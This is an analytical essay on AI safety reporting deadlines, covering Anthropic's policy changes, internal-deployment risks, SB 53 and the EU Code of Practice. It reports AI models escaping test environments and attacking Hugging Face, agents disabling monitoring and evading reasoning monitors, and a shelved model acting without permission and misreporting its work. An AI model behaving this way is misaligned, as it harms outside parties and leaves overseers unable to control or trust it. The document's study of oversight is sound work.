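One goal shows how Anthropic grades itself. In February 2026 the company set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties held between April and September. The goal was specific, and by its own account Anthropic met it early. But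 the company wrote the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed. The bounties it used were for the biological filters, although the goal also named chemical weapons.

An easier goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic marked this goal as achieved in April, then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. This was an improvement, because a company can launch a project on time without the project ever producing anything.

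Competition is a much weaker argument against strict reporting rules than against pausing. A developer that stops training alone may fall behind, but one that publishes a report every six months loses little even if its competitors publish nothing. Competition can justify redacting a technical method, as McCandlish argued, but it does not explain why Anthropic needs to be able to lengthen the interval without notice or decide for itself which models require outside review. Anthropic could have given up its unilateral limit and kept its reporting rules as strict as before.

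Version 3 made Anthropic's reporting commitments stricter in some ways. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent, and the public has since received two Risk Reports on schedule and learned of the missing biological filters. But Anthropic had promised under version 2.2 to stop if its safeguards fell short, whereas it can now report that a risk is high and go ahead if it explains why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

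Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3 among decisions he thought conflicted with Anthropic's stated concern for safety. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly decisions that favored safety, including the delay of its Mythos model and its support for California's AI safety law. Those decisions are evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but an outsider cannot tell from them which of its current promises will still be in force in a year.

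Anthropic is already considering another revision, intended to keep humans in control of how it develops its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. If the revision takes effect before February, the third Risk Report will also appear under different rules from the last one.

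## Models in internal use and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some models that only its own staff use, but most reporting promises take effect only when a model is released publicly. A developer bound only by such a promise can use a model internally for months without having to publish a report on it. This gap became hard to ignore in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. One of the two models was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

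### Dangers that begin before release

A year and a half earlier, in January 2025, METR had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing models before release was not enough. Such tests suit cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger their users. But a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

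METR worries about theft, misuse by employees, and models that pursue goals nobody intended. A thief who takes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run a copy without the company's safeguards. An employee could use the model in secret for ideological or practical reasons. A model that acts on its own could sabotage research or copy its weights to outside computers, and it could misbehave even during training. Switching the model off prevents misuse by employees, but thieves can still take the weights while the company stores them.

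METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asks them to publish their policies on disclosing such capabilities and on limiting the risks of internal use. It wants better protection for whistleblowers so that the public can trust companies to follow those policies. It does not ask developers to publish every result immediately. METR points out that someone who finds an unknown software flaw can act responsibly without announcing it immediately, and that secrecy about a model's abilities gives some protection against theft.

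Outsiders can learn from a published policy how a company plans to handle a dangerous result, but not whether it has had one. A duty to report results from internal models would give them that information.

Companies are also using internal models for more of their work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. Many of its employees use GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

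A model in that position could do damage without escaping. In a passage of the GPT-6.2 system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI describes how a model could alter evaluation results or mislead researchers about their experiments. The compromised work might look ordinary, pass human review and weaken the safety measures for later models.

When models escape, they can harm people who have nothing to do with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was as if a new airplane had crashed during a test flight and hit people who weren't even passengers.

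### Release or calendar

Developers already test a model and write a system card when they release it, so a release is the most convenient trigger for a report. Some AI safety researchers would prefer reports on fixed dates, such as every quarter.

They expect that if a report holds up a launch, which is already complicated and urgent, managers will press safety staff to finish it regardless of quality. A report due after the end of a quarter doesn't hold up any product. But fixed dates can also create pressure, as Anthropic said of its three-month testing interval. A quarterly report would avoid this only if it covered whatever tests the company had finished and didn't require a full new round each time.

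If every safety duty falls due at launch, staff and regulators may also come to treat the launch as the dangerous step and everything before it as safe. But by launch, employees may have used the model for months, and someone may already have stolen a copy.

The most serious problem is that a release trigger never applies to a model that stays inside the company. It also gives the company a reason to keep a worrying model internal, because releasing it would require a report. This matters most when internal models are far ahead of public ones, since outsiders then have no similar model to judge by.

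Under the quarterly proposal, a company would report on an unreleased model if the model was much more capable than the public ones and staff had used it for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, the rule could apply only to models above a certain level of ability and let the company wait a few months before publishing. The proposal's weak point is that a company could stretch the meaning of "much more capable". The length of internal use is easier to define, but outsiders cannot know when that use begins unless the company tells them.

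Suppose a model enters internal use on 1 March, worrying test results arrive on 10 March, and the company releases the model on 20 June.

| Rule | Publication date | Days after the results | If the company never releases the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the day of release | 20 June | 102 | No report |
| Quarterly report, due 30 days after the quarter ends | 30 April | 51 | 30 April |
| Report due 30 days after internal use begins | 31 March | 21 | 31 March |
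| Report due when internal use begins | 1 March | The report comes 9 days too early to include them | 1 March, without the results |

The quarterly rule halves the wait, and the public learns of the problem 51 days before it can use the model. If the company cancels the release, the quarterly report still appears, but a rule triggered by release would never require one.

Quarterly reporting can be slower than reporting at release. If the same results arrived on 2 April, the second-quarter report would be due on 30 July, 119 days later, while a report at release would come after 79 days. For results that arrive on a random day, the wait under the quarterly rule ranges from 30 to about 121 days and averages about 75. A company could promise to publish on whichever date comes first. The public would then wait 51 days in the original example and 79 days in the April one, and would still get a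 report if the company never released the model.

### Reporting before internal use

A report published before internal use would not have included the worrying results, even though requiring one looks like the strictest rule in the table. To include them, the company would have had to finish its tests before letting staff use the model. METR's recommendation to test before widespread internal use comes close to this. Requiring companies to publish the results by then would go further, and the researchers who favour quarterly reports argue against it.

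They think it would make the rush worse, because staff would be waiting to use each new model. It would also be hard to define when internal use begins. A few researchers may try an early version while training continues, so the rule would have to specify which version and how many users count. And companies would resist describing unreleased products, especially if their rivals did not have to.

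The same researchers accept that a quarterly report may appear after the danger has begun. They would treat results from an earlier model as evidence about the next one. If a company's safeguards are strong enough for any model it is likely to train within six months, a report on today's model gives some reassurance about one that staff will start using in two months. This works only while progress is gradual and the company keeps its safeguards that far ahead of its models.

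Those conditions are harder to meet now. METR's best guess was that AI progress had become about twice as fast by October 2026, though its range was wide. If that is right, a company would have to report every six or seven weeks to keep the amount of progress between reports the same as it was with quarterly reporting before the speedup. Supporters of the quarterly proposal allow for this, since they want shorter intervals if AI starts to speed up AI research.

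An alternative is to audit the organisation instead of each model. Auditors would examine the company's rules on when to test and what to publish, and check whether staff follow them. Nobody would have to decide which version of a model triggers the reporting deadline. However, the public might learn only that the company had followed its procedures, and not what it had found in testing.

### What rivals could learn

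Reports on unreleased models could help competitors. If a developer published its internal test scores and described how its staff use a model, rivals would learn which lines of research are working and could use the figures to raise money. If the developer also gave many outside researchers access to the model, competitors could train their own models on the model's answers, a practice known as distillation.

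One reply is that the leading companies already compete about as hard as they can. People in the industry and their investors often know roughly what rivals have built, so secrecy may mainly keep the public and its representatives uninformed. Foreign governments may find out anyway, as the Soviet Union found out about the atomic bomb while the Manhattan Project was keeping it secret from most of Congress.

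The dispute depends largely on how much such reports would speed up competitors, which nobody seems to have measured. It also depends on how a closer race would affect safety. A company with a smaller lead might spend less on precautions, but better-informed governments and customers might push it to spend more. The balance would also change if a rule required every company to report, rivals included.

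A developer can warn the public about a danger without telling rivals much about how to build the model. It could disclose, for example, that an unreleased model tried to get around its restrictions in 12 of 1,000 tasks. Reporting on automated research is harder, as the dispute over Anthropic's redactions showed.

Companies don't always keep unreleased models secret, either. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. About two months later, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the company disclosed that it had taken the same model offline because of its bad behavior. The model, which was designed to work alone for long periods, had repeatedly tried to get around its restrictions and in one case had posted publicly against instructions. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and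 then resumed limited internal use.

OpenAI may not have known about these problems in May. But it had already revealed in its announcement that the model existed and what it could do, so a safety report at that point would have given away less than usual. thezvi praised the company for accepting the downsides of the pause and for describing the problems in detail. A promise to report only on released models would have required neither the announcement nor the later disclosure.

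### How long the public waited in 2026

The table gives the time from event to disclosure for five cases in which models under test or in training reached real systems outside their intended limits. The last column gives a range where only the month of an event is public.

| Case | Event | Public disclosure | Days from the start of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July, full reports on 26 August | 5, 10 and 46 |
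| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic on 30 July | 91 to 120 |
| Google | May | A press report, which Google confirmed about 19 September | About 111 to 141, counting to Google's confirmation |
| UK AI Security Institute's own runs | 25–28 July | Reports on 4–5 August | 10 or 11 |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI on 25 September | 5 |

None of these disclosures is known to have resulted from a promise to publish by a set date. California sets deadlines for reporting some incidents to the state, but those reports do not go directly to the public. The AI Security Institute is a government body, so a developer's promise would have covered the institute's runs only if the developer had also agreed to report on outside testing.

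In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack first. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it announced this the next day. The announcement came ten days after the attack began, mostly because OpenAI had not realised that its agents were responsible.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make companies discover incidents sooner, and it may even give them a reason not to look. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in his lawsuit that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, according to CBS News. No court has ruled on the allegation. If companies had to publish the dates of both the event and its discovery, outsiders could at least tell slow detection from slow reporting.

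Under the quarterly rule from the earlier example, an incident in April or May would have been due for publication on 30 July. Anthropic disclosed its case that day, while Google confirmed its own 51 days later, and only after a press report. The quarterly report on the July attack would not have been due until 30 October, more than three months after OpenAI announced the attack. Serious incidents therefore need their own reporting trigger, with a deadline measured in days.

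The early announcement and the full report also serve different purposes. Other companies could begin checking their own test environments once OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. The investigations published 36 days later, on 26 August, could explain far more. A developer could promise a short notice within a few days and a full account some weeks later, so it would not have to choose between speed and accuracy.

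Five cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and they include only incidents that somebody has disclosed. An incident from May that nobody has mentioned by December already has a longer delay than any in the table, but cannot appear there. An average of the known delays would therefore probably be too low.

Many incidents are probably missing from the public record. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These are not confirmed attacks, and some may have been minor. Without the date and severity of each incident, outsiders cannot tell how many deserved a public report or how long each took to become public.

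Bonta alleges that the full extent of the risk is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about it. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson disputes this, pointing to the detailed technical and independent reports that followed the attack, and argues that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has found. Both could be partly right. OpenAI published a great deal about the Hugging Face attack, but the public can't learn about other incidents from a thorough report on one.

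### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Much of what the public knows about the reasons comes from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the main problems were that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify.

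Jain described safety decisions as a trade-off in remarks quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, but a model that keeps trying may also be more willing to go beyond what the user has allowed.

Outsiders therefore know what kinds of failure OpenAI found but not how often they occurred. The description would fit a model that oversteps its limits in one task in ten or one in 1,000. OpenAI appears not to have published a system card for the model, and without a release it was not obliged to. It could also have postponed the launch without explanation, so Jain's account disclosed more than a promise to publish at release would have required.

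Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate why the shelved model got worse and to keep refining it. If staff use it in the meantime, they will face the same failures that made OpenAI decide not to release it to customers. They may understand the risks better than customers would, but they may also give it access to more sensitive systems.

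A duty to report on shelved models could discourage companies from shelving them if the decision to cancel a release triggered the report, because a manager could avoid the bad publicity by launching a borderline model. A quarterly report would remove that incentive, since the company would have to publish the results whether or not it released the model.

The missing scores also make the next models harder to judge. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, according to the card's overview as quoted by thezvi. This resembles one of the problems that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, though the tests may measure different things. If OpenAI had published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests, readers could see whether the released models were better in this respect or about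 as bad.

### What OpenAI tested before using GPT-6.2 Astra internally

The GPT-6.2 system card has a separate section on internal deployment. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before OpenAI widened internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments, and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them. thezvi adds that the controls on internal use are similar to those on outside customers.

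These steps seem to meet METR's minimum, which is to test before widespread internal use. They don't show that OpenAI finished its tests before the first employees used the model, because some internal use must have begun before OpenAI could widen it. To check the order, a reader would need the dates when internal use began and widened, and the dates and results of the tests in between.

OpenAI set out a general rule in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the day after it published the card. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It relies more on isolation and monitoring during research, because it is less certain how the model will behave. It also says it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

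OpenAI's safety reviews already require it to decide on a particular day whether employees may use a model for practical work, so it could promise to publish the main results within 30 days of that decision. In the earlier example, the deadline would have fallen 21 days after the worrying results. The promise would not delay internal use, and it would also cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra if employees had used it.

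OpenAI has proposed an even earlier checkpoint for its own decisions. On 28 September, the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework.

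Any report on internal use also depends on how well the company can monitor its models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. thezvi notes that, according to the GPT-6.2 card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If its monitors miss incidents, a company can honestly report that it found none. A report would therefore be more informative if it included how often the monitors caught planted examples of bad behaviour.

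OpenAI also describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally deployed model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier. This matters because a model can help improve AI systems without ever being available to customers, and a report at release would come too late for anyone to learn about that work while it was happening.

Outsiders may learn more from Apollo Research, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot. As thezvi reports, a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI. One of the claims it will examine is that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports, one on internal deployment. It can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses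 to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

According to NPR, Apollo must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But someone who has seen a model misbehave in internal use may be reluctant to approach an assessor who has to tell the company before they talk.

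## Deadlines set by law: California and the European Union

Anthropic wrote its own reporting intervals and can change them, and OpenAI set the terms on which outside assessors may talk to its staff. California and the European Union have now set some deadlines by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules. Both laws require a report on a powerful new model at about the time of its release, though much of the most useful information goes only to officials. The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024 did not set a deadline for such reports.

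### What developers must publish in California

SB 53 covers "frontier models", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. A company whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would therefore not take on those duties until 2028.

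A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. It can put all this in a system card.

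The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Most of the tests in OpenAI's addenda, such as those on mental health and harassment, cover risks outside this definition.

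SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of users and makes no exception for "experimental" releases. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish its summary on the day it opened the model to the public, not weeks later. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. Google might rely on this exemption for an early preview like the one it gave cybersecurity defenders before the general release of Gemini 4 Argon, but it would have to show that the defenders had access mainly to test the model, not to use it.

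The law partly leaves it to large developers to decide when an updated model requires a new report. Each developer's framework must describe how it determines whether a modification is substantial enough. OpenAI could likewise decide what counted as major when it promised to update its hub with "major model updates".

The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must publish the framework, follow it, and review it every year. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public may learn of a weaker rule a month after it took effect. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

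Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a company had used a claim of trade secrecy to hide a bad result.

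A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to file a required incident report, makes a prohibited misleading statement or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and the law sets no separate fine for each day of delay, whereas daily fines under the American rule on clinical trials could add up to $1 million for a single trial after about 100 days. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing faces no fine under this law.

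### What California receives in confidence

SB 53 partly covers internal deployment, but it requires developers to report only to the state. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, and the office must limit access to staff who need to see them.

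In the earlier example, with worrying results on 10 March and a release on 20 June, the state might learn of the results by around the end of May, but the public would not learn of them until the release. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that assesses internal use less often has less to send.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. The framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", for risks from models that get around oversight.

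Incident reports have tighter deadlines. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

The definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that the deadline may rarely apply. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

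Whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face depends on this wording. The attack injured nobody, and nobody has claimed damage near $1 billion, so the deception clause is the most likely to apply. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, but lawyers could argue over whether they deceived OpenAI to do so and whether the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. If the clause applies, the report was due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, two weeks before the deadline.

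A month after that announcement, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". OpenAI has supported stricter rules for everyone while also resisting claims that it broke the existing ones.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, thought OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law.

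The Midas Project argued that a high cybersecurity risk rating required special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this.

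OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The timing weakens OpenAI's defence, because by the time a company explains a rule in a model's system card, it has already decided how the rule applies to that model. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have read the rule the same way a month earlier.

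The evidence on autonomy is also uncertain. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes a model that can "take on long-running tasks" and that users can steer while it works. This does not settle the dispute, because a model that can do long tasks under supervision may not be able to work alone for days.

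The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing such laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty is publicly known. Because no court or regulator has published a decision, other developers still don't know whether they can interpret ambiguous parts of their frameworks in their own favour when they release a model.

### The missing risk tiers

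OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, three months after the complaint. It has four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each is meant to have tiers from one to three, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and lists no tiers for it.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of breaking the law at least three times that year. OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements.

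SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, and their results. If OpenAI gave Astra a tier, the tier looks like a result that belongs in the summary. If it did not, OpenAI can point out that it promised in its framework to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It could also argue that readers learn more from the detailed test results in its system cards than from a number from one to three.

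That argument holds for cybersecurity. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, and the top cyber tier in the new framework describes similar abilities, so a reader can make a fair guess at the missing tier. But the Midas Project notes that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so readers have no overall rating for the danger behind the incidents of 2026. The second tier for loss of control includes a model's ability to evade monitoring of its written reasoning, so publishing a tier would have committed OpenAI to a view on whether its models could do this.

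### The state goes to court under other laws

California has sued OpenAI, but not over a missed reporting deadline. The state subpoenaed the company in late September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance law.

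The choice is understandable because SB 53 provides a fine but no power to make a company change its practices. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to do that and, the Associated Press reports, to give up profits from those practices. Each violation of the Unfair Competition Law carries a civil penalty of at most $2,500, so 400 violations would equal the maximum for one violation of SB 53. However, a court can count many violations if a company misled many people.

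The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state proves this, whether the breach violated SB 53 will depend on which policies OpenAI broke. A large developer violates the law by breaking its published framework, but OpenAI could break an internal rule on supervising tests without breaking that framework.

Private groups have also turned to the Unfair Competition Law because they cannot sue for penalties under SB 53. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with Public Citizen and two other organisations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants and seeks court orders rather than money.

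Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two more bills on AI safeguards and an executive order on AI oversight, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But CBS News also reports that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### What the European Union requires

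The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by that date, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

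The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company writes a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the EU market. The report describes the model, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It includes reports from outside evaluators and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did. The company gives the report to the Commission's AI Office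 by the time of release. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies a shorter interim report and the office considers that the company is acting in good faith.

The company must update the report when it has reason to think that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. A new jailbreak or new tools that make the model more capable could be reason enough. If the reason is the company's own change to the model, it must finish the update before releasing the modified version. It must also send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or is at least as safe as a model already assessed. The company must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of completing it.

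The Code's deadlines for incidents depend on the harm, and most are shorter than California's.

| Incident | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it is also a critical safety incident | 2 days |
| Theft of model weights in which nobody is hurt | No deadline, unless it leads to catastrophic harm | 5 days |
| A death | 15 days, if loss of control or stolen weights caused it | 10 days |
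| Imminent risk of death or serious injury from a critical safety incident | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

After first reporting an incident to the AI Office, a company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after resolving it. This schedule allows for the time it takes to understand an incident after learning of it.

The public gets far less information. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one. OpenAI's cautiously written Frontier Governance Framework also serves as its public summary for the Code.

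Until August 2026, the Commission could not fine a company for breaking these rules. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, restrict or recall a model, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Quick fines are unlikely, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. A lack of fines in the first few months would therefore not show that the Commission had chosen to rely on voluntary compliance, the FDA's approach.

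### The two laws side by side

| Element | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | Deployment, substantial modification, the calendar (for internal use) or an incident | Release in the EU, a change that affects the safety argument, the calendar or an incident |
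| Deadline | By deployment; every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets; 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | By release, or up to 15 business days later; six-monthly updates; 2 to 15 days for incidents |
| Content | A public summary of risk assessments and results, and a confidential one on internal use | A full report to the AI Office, and a public summary if necessary |
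| Withholding rule | Redactions on set grounds, which the developer must describe | The AI Office gets nearly everything, while the public summary can leave out sensitive material |
| Outside check | None required, but the developer must disclose any outsiders' role | Independent evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office can test models |
| Consequence | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

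The gap between the maximum penalties in California and the EU grows with a company's revenue. The California maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The EU maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, or 3%.

California considered stricter rules in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the bill would have required annual third-party audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties based on the cost of computing. Other states have since taken up some of these ideas. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028.

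The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) would set federal rules on what developers disclose about their models, but Congress has not passed it. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

### Does enforcing a company's own promises make them vaguer?

SB 53 specifies which subjects a large developer's framework must cover but hardly limits what the developer promises on each. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer can then break the law by missing a precise promise, but it almost never could if it had promised only to act "as appropriate".

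If Anthropic's old promise to test every three months had been part of a framework under SB 53, for example, finishing three days late could have cost the company up to $1 million. A competitor that had promised to test "regularly" would have owed nothing, even if it had tested half as often.

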